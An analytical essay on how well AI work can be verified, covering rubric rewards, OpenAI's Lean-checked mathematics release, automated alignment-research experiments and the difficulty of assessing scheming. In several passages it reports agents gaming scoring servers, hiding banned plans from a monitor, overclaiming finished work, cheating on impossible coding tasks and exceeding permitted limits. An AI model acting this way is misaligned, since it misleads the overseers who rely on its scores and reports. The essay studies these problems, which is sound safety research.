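| Testing is dangerous | Finding out whether a powerful AI would seize control if it could | A safer test, if its results carry over to the real case |
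| The judges aren't good enough | Spotting a kind of flaw that no reviewer knows about | Better judges, or AI assistants that reviewers can trust |

Money helps most with the first obstacle, though some checks would exceed any budget. A comment on *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* gives the example of counting how many ways of assigning "true" or "false" to the variables in a logical formula make the whole formula true. Everyone agrees on what would count as the right answer, but the simplest way to find it is to try every assignment. A formula with 100 variables has 2¹⁰⁰ assignments, about 1.3 × 10³⁰, and a computer that tried a billion a second would need 40 trillion years.

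The commenter contrasts this with choosing the best fridge according to one's own long-term values. A faster computer doesn't help a shopper who hasn't yet worked out what "best" means. *Benchmarking Real Work* similarly divides fuzzy tasks into those with an unclear goal and those with a clear goal where it's hard to tell whether it has been met. An unclear goal is a sixth obstacle, and a funder has to deal with it before spending anything on the other five.

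Waiting makes an AI system's work easier to evaluate only if later events show whether the work was good. Nobody may be able to judge a company's strategy memo on the day an AI system writes it, but six months later developers can check its predictions and train on the results. Waiting helps much less with a proposed programme of alignment research. Experts who disagree about it now may still disagree in two years, and for some safety questions the event that revealed the answer would be the catastrophe itself.

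AI tools help with some kinds of verification more than others. Cunningham expects verification to be easy where the truth is a matter of human judgement and hard where it depends on facts about the outside world. A model can learn to predict whether readers will find a letter polite, but somebody still has to test a drug on patients to learn whether it works.

Testing a new cancer drug is expensive, slow and somewhat dangerous, but doctors can measure whether patients who take it live longer, and governments already know how to organise and pay for such trials. An overall safety assessment of a powerful AI faces every obstacle in the table. Hiring more reviewers would solve the problem of how much there is to read, but not the others. A rule that put the drug and the assessment in one "hard-to-measure" category would treat them alike, even though money can solve only the drug's testing problem.

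### Judgement inside measurable tasks

A single task can also combine measurable work with fuzzy judgement. In a comment on Leike's *Alignment is not solved*, a reader argued that fuzzy judgement occurs throughout research, so nobody can audit it as a separate part. A model that writes a new codebase, for example, makes dozens of fuzzy decisions about how to organise the code, what to plot and which patterns look interesting enough to report. If Leike's remedy is to check the fuzzy parts more carefully, the reader said, he first has to know where they are.

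The reader thought this was worse when one model, or a few closely related ones, does all the research. Human science corrects itself partly because different groups make different mistakes and criticise one another. Copies of a model would tend to make the same mistakes.

Leike agreed that shared errors were a concern. He expected people to keep evaluating the important results for some time, so they could notice a repeated mistake and instruct the models to avoid it. He replied that there are lots of fuzzy decisions but most "arguably don't matter that much".

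Both could be right. Suppose a project involves 200 such decisions and only two affect its conclusion. Then 99% of them don't matter, as Leike says, but a reviewer who has time to check only 20, chosen at random, has a 19% chance of seeing at least one of the two that do. Leike's answer works if reviewers can tell which decisions are important. Sometimes they can, by having an AI system repeat the analysis with other reasonable choices to see whether the result changes. But this misses any important decision that no person or model suggested varying.

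Software provides some evidence that these decisions matter even where tests exist. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, found that project maintainers would have rejected many AI-written code changes that passed the tests of a popular benchmark. Besides whether the program runs correctly, maintainers care about things such as whether other people will be able to change it later.

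### Turning judgement into a checklist

People can sometimes make a fuzzy task more measurable by listing what a good result would contain. In 2026 one researcher asked 12 OpenAI models, released over several years, to reproduce a well-known experiment on AI debate. In that experiment, two players take turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a small neural network, with one arguing for the right digit and the other for a wrong one. Each model had three attempts, which the researcher marked against 14 requirements for a correct version.

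Almost all attempts to reproduce the experiment failed until GPT-5, which seemed to acquire the ability suddenly. But models had been meeting more and more of the requirements since GPT-3.5. Some later failures were small but serious, such as a missing minus sign on the liar's turns that made the two players cooperate instead of compete.

The checklist also matters for training. In DeepSeek's method, a model learns nothing from a group of attempts that all fail, but it can learn when one attempt meets five requirements and another meets nine, because their scores differ. The researcher points out that in 2023 the attempts were so poor that even this list would have given them similar scores, so the task would have looked unverifiable. Some tasks may look hard to measure today because models are still bad at them. But this was a single task. The researcher could write the 14 requirements only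 because the correct method had been published in 2018, and nobody has such a list for a new theory of alignment.

When developers train a model with rubric rewards, a second model marks each answer against written criteria, and the training process rewards high marks. *CAPE* (Ball, 2025) describes how DeepSeek used a version of this for mathematical proofs in its model DeepSeekMath-V2. The marking model had to name the faults it found as well as give a score, and a further check caught faults it had made up. DeepSeekMath-V2 solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the Putnam, a university competition on which the best human score was 90. These results are strong evidence for rubrics in mathematics, where a proof is either valid or not, but weaker evidence about subjects where experts would write different rubrics.

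Ball wants to go much further. In his method, CAPE, developers write their requirements as policies that a computer can run. A language model converts each answer from the model being trained into a structured description, a program tests it against the policy, and the developers train the model on corrected answers. Ball argues that most requirements seem subjective only because people state them without context.

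To test this, he had five people rate 500 AI outputs in three ways. He measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which corrects for the agreement that chance alone would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means that raters agree no more often than chance would predict, and 1 means that they always agree.

| What raters did | Agreement | Kappa |
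|---|---|---|
| Answered "Is this good medical advice?" | 63.2% | 0.42 |
| Answered whether the advice recommends only drugs on the hospital's approved list and warns of conditions that rule a drug out | 84.7% | 0.73 |
| Ran a written policy on the output and reported the verdict | 98.9% | 0.98 |

The rise from 0.42 to 0.73 is more informative than the near-perfect agreement in the last row, because in both of those cases people had to read and judge. In the last row they were reporting a program's output, so their agreement mainly shows that people can run a program and copy its answer. The 0.42 is also too high for a yes-or-no question. Chance agreement on such a question is at least 50%, so 63.2% agreement gives a kappa of at most (0.632 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5, or about 0.26. Raters must have had a third answer available, or Ball must have counted agreement in some other way.

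Even if the figures are right, the raters were answering a different question in each row. A patient might have a cough and sudden weight loss, and an AI system might recommend an approved cough medicine and correctly warn about a drug interaction, but not suggest a scan for cancer. The advice passes the policy, and all five raters would agree that it does, but most doctors would call it bad advice. The hospital could add a rule about weight loss, and after enough such cases its policy might become quite good, but it couldn't tell from high agreement how many rules were still missing.

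Ball reports that CAPE reduced policy violations by 81% compared with direct preference optimisation, a common way of training models on people's preferences, across 109,500 examples in six fields. CAPE beat preference training consistently only when the language model's structured descriptions were more than 90% accurate, and it had no advantage below 85%. These results come from the method's own developer, and CAPE trains models to avoid violating explicit policies, which is what the evaluation measured. They show that developers can get a model to follow written requirements, which is useful to a hospital or a bank, but not that the requirements were the right ones.

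Ball thinks fixed context can't settle whether prose is beautiful, a joke is funny or an idea is novel, but he considers these a small share of what goes wrong in practice. In his case studies, 89% of the problems companies had with deployed models were objectively checkable. That share would probably be lower in alignment research, where spotting a novel idea is a large part of choosing what to work on.

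His test for everything else is whether there is "a fact of the matter". If there is, he says, people can verify it with a program or a trained model. He overlooks the case that matters most for alignment, where there is a fact but people may be unable to verify it. Whether a model is scheming is a matter of fact, but experts who agree completely on what the word means might still be unable to find out.

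### Whether skill crosses the boundary

If training on measurable tasks also improved hard-to-measure abilities, a government couldn't favour one kind of ability without favouring the other. Subsidies for better AI mathematics would also make AI better at judging evidence, and limits on automated AI research would slow that improvement. Karpathy has his "fingers crossed" for such generalisation but doesn't count on it.

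For a clean test of transfer, researchers would train one copy of a model on mathematics with verifiable rewards and another for just as long on something unrelated, then ask people to compare the copies' essays or research plans without knowing which copy wrote which. These judges could detect an improvement in writing, but on hard-to-supervise tasks a model that had only become more persuasive might seem wiser to them. Experiments can therefore show transfer to tasks that are expensive or slow to check much more easily than to the tasks that worry alignment researchers.

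Skill at checking answers seems to carry over between subjects when a reference answer is available. Ball cites research from 2025 in which models with 7 billion parameters, small by current standards, judged answers in several subjects without training labels from each one. Different models' judgments also largely agreed in medicine, chemistry and economics. But experts had written a reference answer to every question, so the models only had to check whether two answers matched, which is far easier than judging an answer to a question that nobody has solved.

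METR measures a model's time horizon, meaning how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In 2025 METR also rated its tasks for "messiness", meaning features of real work that tidy tests leave out. Models did worse on the messier tasks but were improving on them at a similar pace, which counts against a sharp boundary. However, METR needed a way to score every task, so even its messy ones were fairly measurable. *Benchmarking Real Work* makes this criticism of time-horizon task sets in general, arguing that they contain too few fuzzy tasks and that long software projects done by people contain more of them.

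Later research suggests that many tests still leave out ordinary features of work. *Harder than the Task* (Barres, Barton and colleagues, 2026) examined 522 prominent benchmarks for six conditions that people meet in organisations, such as needing a colleague's approval or finding that someone else holds the relevant information. Only 118 benchmarks, or 23%, claimed to include any of the six, and work with colleagues was nearly absent. Two of the four authors work at Mercor, a company that supplies AI developers with tasks written by experts, so it stands to gain if developers want broader tests.

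One example is a personnel officer who has to find some employees' official start dates after a merger. The calculation is trivial, but the officer has to get the information before a deadline from a handbook, a merger agreement, an outside consultant and former employees, some of whom contradict one another. Anyone who knows the correct dates can mark the answer in seconds. An ability like this goes unmeasured because few people have built the test, which is much easier to fix than having no way to tell good answers from bad. A government that sorted abilities by existing benchmarks would confuse these two problems.

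### 722 mathematics manuscripts

Mathematics should be well on the measurable side of the boundary. This got an unusually large test on 6 October 2026, when OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, covering 372 groups of results. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presents them as a broad range of new results. Many come with proofs in Lean, a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step.

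A better tool made part of research mathematics easier to measure within months. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* described attempts at ten research problems and said that their correctness was hard to establish without expert review. By August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* included a Lean proof for each of ten new results, and the model had translated the arguments into Lean.

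*On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 42% of the results the company released in October came with a complete Lean proof. If that share applies to the 372 groups, about 156 had one and about 216 did not.

When Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians can be almost certain that the conclusion follows from the assumptions, as both are written in Lean. They don't have to trust the model, and a referee doesn't have to search hundreds of pages for a missing step. This can save a specialist months of checking.

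Somebody still has to check that the Lean statement is the theorem people wanted. Suppose mathematicians want to know whether a property holds for every fluid flow of a certain type, but the model's Lean statement covers only some of those flows. Lean will accept a correct proof of that weaker statement without warning. Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Reading a statement is much quicker than reading a proof, but it takes someone who understands both Lean and the problem.

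The written paper may not match the Lean code either. OpenAI had already claimed in September that its model had solved a case of the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. It published a written proof and a Lean version. *Navier-Stokes lost in translation* (2026), by a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge, compares the two. They differ over an estimate in one lemma, an intermediate result that the main proof uses. The code also often imposes stronger conditions than the paper on how fast certain functions can change. The Lean check therefore does not guarantee that the written proof is correct.

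Hansen doesn't think the error is fatal. He thinks the code solves the problem, but in a different way from the paper, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026). OpenAI said its models might have produced two different proofs. If so, mathematicians have one proof they can trust and another they can read, and must work out how the two are related.

A dispute in physics shows that people can agree about a proof and still disagree about what it achieved. On 26 October OpenAI said its model had proved that Yang–Mills theory, part of the mathematics behind particle physics, exists in a rigorous sense, and called this part of another million-dollar prize problem. The mathematical physicist Peter Woit objects in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the official description of the prize specifically excludes this sort of existence proof. Such a proof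 shows that something exists as a limit of approximations without establishing enough about its properties. In a later post, *The Shepherds Release the Flock*, he complains that the physicists OpenAI chose to assess the work mainly checked that the Lean code agreed with the written claims. Checking the proof in Lean can't settle whether OpenAI or Woit has read the prize rules correctly.

Lean doesn't assess the quality of the explanation either. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) describes a senior mathematician who tried to read the paper on one of his favourite problems and found it unintelligible. He said that as a journal editor he would have put it "straight into the bin". Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reports that Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some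 of the texts AI slop, although another mathematician thought the papers he looked at cited earlier work better than before.

These complaints also bear on whether skill at measurable tasks carries over to hard-to-measure ones. The model could find proofs that had escaped experts for decades, but it wasn't as good at explaining them. This isn't a controlled comparison, since OpenAI had asked for solutions and might have got clearer papers by asking for those too. But it fits a prediction by the reader who argued with Leike. The reader thought models currently connect proofs with good explanations because people have written many examples of both, and expected the connection to weaken as models moved beyond what people can do.

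Recognising important results is also a job for people. In December, outside researchers noticed that an OpenAI proof contained the answer to a more significant question than the one the model had been set. This question was about the limits of the circuits that computers use. Part of the proof was already public, and its logic had been formally checked, before anyone recognised its importance. Fraza's *Штучний інтелект OpenAI несподівано розв'язав складну математичну задачу*, which relays a report in *New Scientist*, doesn't identify the proof as one of the 722.

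The results without Lean proofs are less secure. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported that OpenAI withdrew the three within a day of release because of a sign error. The error broke an argument in one paper, and the other two relied on a construction from that paper. Zvi (2026), in *New Math from OpenAI*, says none of the three had a Lean proof. OpenAI repaired 14 other manuscripts, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level.

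Three withdrawals out of 722 is a rate of 0.4%, but that rate is a poor guide to how many mistakes remain, because nobody had checked most of the unformalised papers closely by then. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expected most of the results to be right or repairable and some to contain errors, perhaps serious ones. At the end of November Infobae still put the formalised share at about 42%, though it relied largely on reporting from October. Until experts or Lean have checked the remaining results, mathematicians can treat them as promising leads but shouldn't rely on them as theorems.

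Even the model's success rate is unclear. OpenAI gave it about 4,000 problems, so 372 groups of results is a rate of roughly 9%, while Leech and colleagues mention a rate of 45% from an earlier announcement. The rate depends heavily on which problems OpenAI chose and whether it counts partial solutions. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the problems the model failed to solve so that others can judge which kinds of mathematics it does poorly on.

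A developer that used formal proofs in a safety case would face many of the same questions. It might prove that a model never sends data to an outside computer, then discover that the statement covered only one of several ways to send it. Mathematicians can leave a doubtful proof in a public repository for years while they look for the mistake, with little risk of harm, but the developer has to decide before releasing the model whether the formal statement covers what matters.

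## Whether AI work on alignment can be scored reliably

Alignment researchers have nothing like Lean to check their work, but in 2026 researchers at Anthropic found two parts of the field where a program can score the work. AI agents did very well on both.

### Learning from a weaker teacher

One of these parts belongs to scalable oversight, the methods that help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided. Nobody can yet test such methods on an AI that is smarter than people, so Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, used a small language model in place of the human supervisor and a larger one in place of the smarter AI. The small model labels training examples, such as which of two chat answers is better, and gets many of them wrong. The researcher must use those labels to train the large model to perform better than the small one.

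The score is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

performance gap recovered = (trained model's accuracy − teacher's accuracy) ÷ (accuracy after training on correct labels − teacher's accuracy)

Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time, and the large model would reach 80% if it trained on correct labels. A method that gets the model to 75% with the teacher's labels closes 15 points of the 20-point gap, so it scores 0.75.

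Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four known methods and reached 0.23. They then gave the problem to nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6. Each copy could train models, share findings and code with the others, and submit predictions to a server that returned a score. After five days and 800 hours of combined work, at a cost of about $18,000, the best method scored 0.97. People still helped by giving each copy a different, deliberately vague starting point. Without these, the copies soon settled on similar ideas and made less progress, although they still reached almost three times the researchers' score.

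The score of 0.97 was for judging chat answers. The same method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on code, while another good method scored 0.75 on mathematics and made the model worse on code. Wen and colleagues also tried a method on Claude Sonnet 4 with Anthropic's own training system, and the gain was too small to distinguish from chance. They say this method had scored 0.78 on chat, but Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary for general readers, calls it the most effective method. The method that scored 0.97 may never have been tested this way.

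The agents also found ways to score well without solving the problem. On mathematics, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right, so it ignored the teacher. On code, agents ran the programs to see which ones worked. Some agents got correct labels out of the scoring server by changing their prediction on a single example and checking whether the score rose. The researchers had not predicted these tricks, and when they blocked some, the agents found others. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. But the agents could submit as often as they liked and keep whatever scored best, so luck may have contributed to the winning score.

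A larger limitation is that the server needs the correct labels. Wen and colleagues had them, but people supervising an AI much smarter than themselves often won't. They would have to judge whether a method that copes with a small model's mistakes would also cope with their own, and they couldn't tell that from the score. Anthropic says it deliberately chose a problem unusually well suited to automation. It hopes better methods of this kind could later help train agents on fuzzier tasks.

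### Ten failures that have benchmarks

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten faults that models already have, including deception, agreeing with a user's false beliefs, and obeying instructions an attacker has hidden in a document. Five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each fault for up to 48 hours. An agent would read earlier research and the other agents' results, write a short paper describing a method, and use it to train a small open model for about half an hour. Agents couldn't use benchmark questions or have the small model imitate a stronger one, and a monitoring model read their code before it ran.

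Each failure had three to five benchmarks. On each one, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the distance between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. They combined the results with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers together and takes the nth root. A method that closes 60%, 50% and 10% of the distance on three benchmarks gets

(0.6 × 0.5 × 0.1)^(1/3) ≈ 0.31

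whereas the ordinary average would be 0.40. If the third figure were zero, the geometric mean would be zero too, so an agent couldn't win by improving one benchmark and neglecting the others.

For every failure, the agents' top-scoring method also beat the untrained model on a further benchmark the agents hadn't seen. Chen and colleagues then ran automated audits of the kind Leike describes, in which the agents' methods helped on almost every failure. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents optimised only one benchmark, their method didn't generalise, which suggests that developers who want to score alignment work should measure each failure in several ways.

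Chen and colleagues also paid 28 safety researchers to propose methods, giving each up to eight hours. The researchers supplied 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the researchers never saw how their ideas scored, while the agents saw a score after each attempt and their best method was the best of roughly 150. The result shows that agents search well when they get frequent feedback, but not that they have better first ideas. Starting the agents from the human ideas made little difference.

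The scores probably left out some harm done by the winning methods. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly harmed the model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions. But an appendix to the first version of *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* shows that the winning methods made instruction-following worse on all ten failures, by 9.5 to 12 points on five of them. They passed because the test used only 200 prompts, too few to distinguish a drop of less than about 11 to 13 points from chance. Any one drop could be bad luck, but if rises and falls were equally likely, all ten results would be falls only once in 1,024 times. The true odds are less extreme, because several of the ten runs started from the same model and all used the same prompts, but some harm is still likely. The later version replaced "Reliably" in the title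 with a reference to well-characterised failures, and described general capability as "largely" preserved.

In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 created training data to improve an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, the early version scored 65% on an audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This test is closer to how a company might use automated researchers, but its evidence is weaker because the audit was both the agent's target and the measure of its success. In the main experiment, the agents never optimised for the audits, so the audits tested their work independently.

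Chen and colleagues also looked for cheating and confirmed it in 39 of 1,601 attempts, or 2.4%. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method hoping for a luckier score, which one agent called "just a lottery". Some agents built training data that imitated the benchmarks or tried to disguise a banned plan from the monitor. None of the cheating attempts became a reported method. But Claude Opus 4.8, the model the agents ran on, made the final decision about each suspicious case, so the 2.4% excludes any cheating it couldn't recognise.

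Chen and colleagues point out that agents have nothing to optimise if a failure is too new or too rare to have a benchmark. Other failures may appear only after days of autonomous work, so half-hour experiments wouldn't reveal them. People still have to decide which failures matter and whether the benchmarks represent them well.

### Research questions without a score

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested Claude Opus 4.8 on research with no score to improve. They used the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, so that the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when a model that makes predictions from tables is receiving data unlike the data it was built for. For each question, a researcher who had worked on the original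 paper helped review the agent's attempt as if for the conference.

The agents had six days each, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and computing power for experiments. They did the engineering well. They surveyed earlier research, repaired faulty software on rented machines and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers still rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6.

Both agents began with ideas similar to the human authors', then abandoned the most ambitious ones after small, weak tests. The personas agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting unusual data from the model's internal workings, and when none worked, concluded that no such method would. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this a kind of "proof by example" fallacy. Both agents left more than half of their budget for running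 the model unspent.

The agents had help from AI reviewers, and their own reviewer never recommended acceptance. It raised many of the objections the human experts later made, but it mixed the fatal ones with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims when they should have changed the research. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could train agents on AI reviewers' verdicts if those verdicts are accurate. But both papers were bad, so the experiment can't show whether the reviewers recognised bad research or would have rejected any paper.

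Chen and colleagues had used the same model, so the contrast is striking:

| | Chen and colleagues | Kirgis and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Reduce a known failure on chosen benchmarks | Answer the main question of an unpublished paper |
| Feedback during the work | A score for every method | Written comments from AI reviewers |
| Final judges | An unseen benchmark and AI-run audits | Experts who had studied the question for months |
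| Result | Improvement on all ten failures | Two rejections |

The two experiments also differ in how much the agents could try. Agents in the benchmark study could test about 150 methods per failure, each needing few resources, while each agent in the other study had to produce one finished paper. Kirgis and colleagues tested only two questions, and their reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approaches. The question about data tables had no special connection to alignment, so poor research judgement seems to be a general weakness. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol made nearly all the same mistakes on one of the questions, so the weakness isn't confined to one model. Newer models may do better, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test some of them.

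Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly on unrelated subjects. The personas agent found that training on the style of such answers alone didn't have this effect, and its reviewers found this interesting. So an agent with poor overall judgement can still contribute to alignment research if experts decide which of its findings are worth keeping.

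### Five studies that share an assumption

Judging one paper is still much easier than judging whether a model is safe. In the plan that Bowkis and colleagues examine, each generation of AI agents helps researchers study the next, and people gradually hand over more of the work, much as in Carlsmith's sequence. If the estimated risk of scheming in the overall safety assessment is low enough, the company deploys the new model and uses it to help assess its successor.

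Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if the first agents are honest, because nobody can easily check how researchers interpret alignment proxies, such as the honesty tests in the benchmark study, or how they combine evidence whose errors may be correlated.

Suppose that five studies look for scheming in a new model, and that each has a 10% chance of missing it if it is there. If their errors are independent, the chance that all five miss it is

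0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.00001

or one in 100,000. Now suppose that all five assume that a scheming model would reveal its plans somewhere in its written reasoning. If there is a 2% chance that this is false, and all the studies fail when it is, then all five miss the scheming at least 2% of the time. That is at least 2,000 times as often, even though each study taken alone is as good as before.

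The mistake carries over into the final estimate. Suppose reviewers initially put the chance of scheming at 20%, and an honest model would pass all five studies. If the model passes and they treat the studies as independent, they will conclude that the chance of scheming is about one in 400,000. If they account for the shared assumption, the chance is about one in 200.

Adding five more studies that share the assumption would make the naive calculation far more reassuring, but the chance that all ten miss the scheming would still be at least 2%. Researchers would do better to test the assumption itself. If they reduced the chance that it is false to 0.5%, the chance that all the studies miss the scheming would fall by about three-quarters.

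Reviewers can do this only if they know about the assumption. Some connections are obvious, as when two papers use the same technique, but others are hidden. Bowkis and colleagues note that a group of results can be connected even if no two of them are. For example, when you toss two coins and record how each lands and whether they match, knowing one of these three facts doesn't help you guess another, but any two determine the third. The connections can also change. If a new model learns to manipulate its own training, every study that assumed it couldn't becomes unreliable at the same time.

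Nobody has designed a single decisive experiment that a safety assessment could rest on, though one would avoid most of these problems. An agent could pick out the few most important papers, but people would then have to trust its choice. Engineers who write safety cases sometimes map how pieces of evidence depend on one another, which may help with the connections they know about.

### Mistakes that reviewers are likely to miss

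Human researchers share assumptions and make mistakes too. Physicists believed for much of the nineteenth century that light travelled through an invisible substance called the aether, until experiments and Einstein's theory of relativity persuaded them otherwise. Alignment researchers can't count on the same kind of correction, because feedback from a misaligned superintelligence could arrive too late. Bowkis and colleagues give five reasons why AI systems' mistakes may also be harder to find than human ones:

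1. Developers train agents to produce work that people approve of. This removes the mistakes that people notice and leaves the ones they don't.
2. Agents make mistakes that a person wouldn't, so reviewers may not look for them. An agent might give a test for scheming a file name that reveals its purpose to the model being tested.
3. Agents that share weights and training data tend to be wrong about the same things.
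4. Agents can produce far more research than people can, which leaves more room for hidden connections and less time to review each paper.
5. Solutions for a superintelligence may depend on arguments that people can't follow.

The automated researcher experiments provide some support for the third reason. Almost all (98%) of the methods the agents proposed to stop models agreeing with users' false beliefs were of one type, as were 95% of those against power-seeking. The agents may have converged partly because they read the same papers and saw one another's results, but a safety assessment based on their work would have the same weakness whatever the cause.

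The fifth reason is still a prediction. Wen and colleagues could understand their agents' methods, and checking them took far less time than inventing them would have. This supports Leike, a co-author of the study, who expects judging research to be easier than doing it. But Wen and colleagues expect agents to produce ideas that are hard to verify if developers reward only results.

The best evidence for the first reason comes from people who use AI on difficult work. In Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), Ryan Greenblatt describes working mainly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When he gave Opus 4.5 a small research project, it often skipped substantial parts without mentioning this in its report. Models tended to leave out the trickier parts, where a failure would have been obvious, and then present a long list of what they had done. If he asked whether they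 had followed all the instructions, they usually answered at once that they hadn't.

Using a second AI as a reviewer helped, but not always. Some write-ups convinced reviewers that unfinished work was done, occasionally even when Greenblatt had told the reviewer exactly what kind of cheating to look for. Runs that cheated could look better than honest ones while achieving less, so the reviewers' ratings were sometimes a poor measure of real progress. He thinks models are improving faster at making work look good than at doing it, especially where checking is hard. He thinks this happens because developers grade hard-to-check tasks badly in training and so reward the appearance of success, not because the models are deliberately sabotaging the work.

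This is one researcher's account, and he points out that he gives models unusually hard tasks and lets them run unsupervised for long periods. Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating in their experiment, and their agents tended to withdraw attractive claims and report negative results instead. The team used a later model and told it how experts would grade its work, which may have affected the result.

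Researchers can count dishonest behaviour by setting impossible tasks, so that any claim of success must be false. Bowkis and colleagues cite two such results on coding tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished 29% of the time. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's findings on Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model cheated on 37.5% of impossible coding problems, and on 20% when its instructions discouraged cheating.

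OpenAI reports a much larger improvement on a different measure. After its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test in July 2026, OpenAI built an evaluation of whether models exceed their permitted limits when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without the safeguards that OpenAI uses in its products, and GPT-6 Astra never did. This doesn't show that Astra makes fewer false claims, because a model can stay within its limits and still report dishonestly. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that an absence of observed failures doesn't establish that a model is reliable in every setting.

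Greenblatt expects this kind of progress on tasks where people can see the problem. He gives about a 70% chance that the behaviour he describes will be greatly reduced within a year on work like his, and about 45% that it will almost disappear. But he thinks something similar will very likely persist on tasks where experts disagree and checking is nearly as hard as doing the work. Nobody can measure a cheating rate on those tasks in the same way, because nobody knows in advance which answers are wrong. A falling rate on impossible coding problems is therefore weak evidence that a model's safety research can be trusted.

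### Training better judgement

Developers could try to train agents to weigh evidence well, but rewarding agents for satisfying human judges also rewards any mistakes those judges share. Bowkis and colleagues consider two alternatives.

Developers could train agents on a related task that people can score and rely on the skill generalising to the harder task. For example, an agent could learn to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it would become good at designing experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. The two tasks seem close, since both require understanding why models behave as they do. But without a way to score the designs, nobody can measure whether the skill has carried over. If the existing tests don't measure honesty, the agent may learn only to predict their results. Researchers would need either a much better theory of how models generalise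 or some other way to judge the harder task.

Scalable oversight could provide that other way by splitting a judgement into smaller ones. In a debate, two AI systems argue about a claim until a human judge has to decide only one disputed step. This works best when the claim rests on a chain of reasoning, because one bad step is enough to break it. A safety assessment is different because experts may still disagree about some of the smaller questions, such as how much an experiment on a deliberately misaligned model shows about the real one. And even if people answered every small question correctly, they would still have to combine the answers, which existing methods have no good way to do. In the example of the five studies, a judge could be right about each study's 10% error rate and still be badly wrong about all five together.

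Researchers can test possible solutions on problems with known answers. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts questions that only a specialist can judge, then measuring how much each oversight method helps them. They also suggest having one team use an agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team looks for them with AI help. This would show what kinds of mistakes reviewers miss, which nobody has yet measured well, and whether mistakes are harder to find in AI-written research than in human research.

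They also propose having an agent replace a large body of research with a few new studies that contain most of the same information. A second agent would read only the new studies and try to predict the conclusions of the original papers, and its accuracy would provide a score to train on. An agent could score well by preserving a false conclusion that all the original papers shared, so people would still have to find the mistake, but with far fewer pages to search.

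## Whether a law can define and test the difference

A legislator who wants to restrict some AI capabilities needs a firmer test than researchers do, since researchers can work with a rough score and improve it later. Under a law, a company could lose the right to train models, or an executive could go to jail, depending on the result.

MacAskill wants to restrict AI that can meaningfully automate AI research. In a comment on Forethought's note on differential AI development, a reader thought it would be difficult to draw a bright line around that ability and asked whether anyone had outlined a definition. The only answer in the note is that financial fraud also lacks a complete definition.

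### The comparison with fraud

A legal rule, such as a speed limit, specifies in advance what is forbidden, while a standard, such as a duty to drive carefully, leaves a court to decide afterwards whether someone broke it. Fraud law relies heavily on standards, because dishonest people keep inventing new schemes and a fixed list of banned schemes would show them what was still legal. There is a good case for a standard here too, because an AI developer could train a model to score just below any fixed threshold.

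The comparison also works for a company's intentions. Prosecutors in a fraud case usually have to show what the defendant knew and intended, using emails, accounts and witnesses. MacAskill's narrow monopoly covers training runs aimed at automating AI research. To establish that aim, investigators could look at what managers told investors, which tasks engineers put into the training data, and which abilities they tested during training. They wouldn't need to score the model.

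The comparison with fraud is weaker for the looser version of his rule, which bans the result whatever the developer intended. A trader who tells clients the truth doesn't commit fraud, however much money the clients lose. An AI developer has no equally simple way to stay within the law, because ordinary improvements in programming and reasoning also make a model better at AI research. Everyone who builds a better general model therefore comes closer to breaking the law, and a court would have only the word "meaningfully" as a guide to who had broken it.

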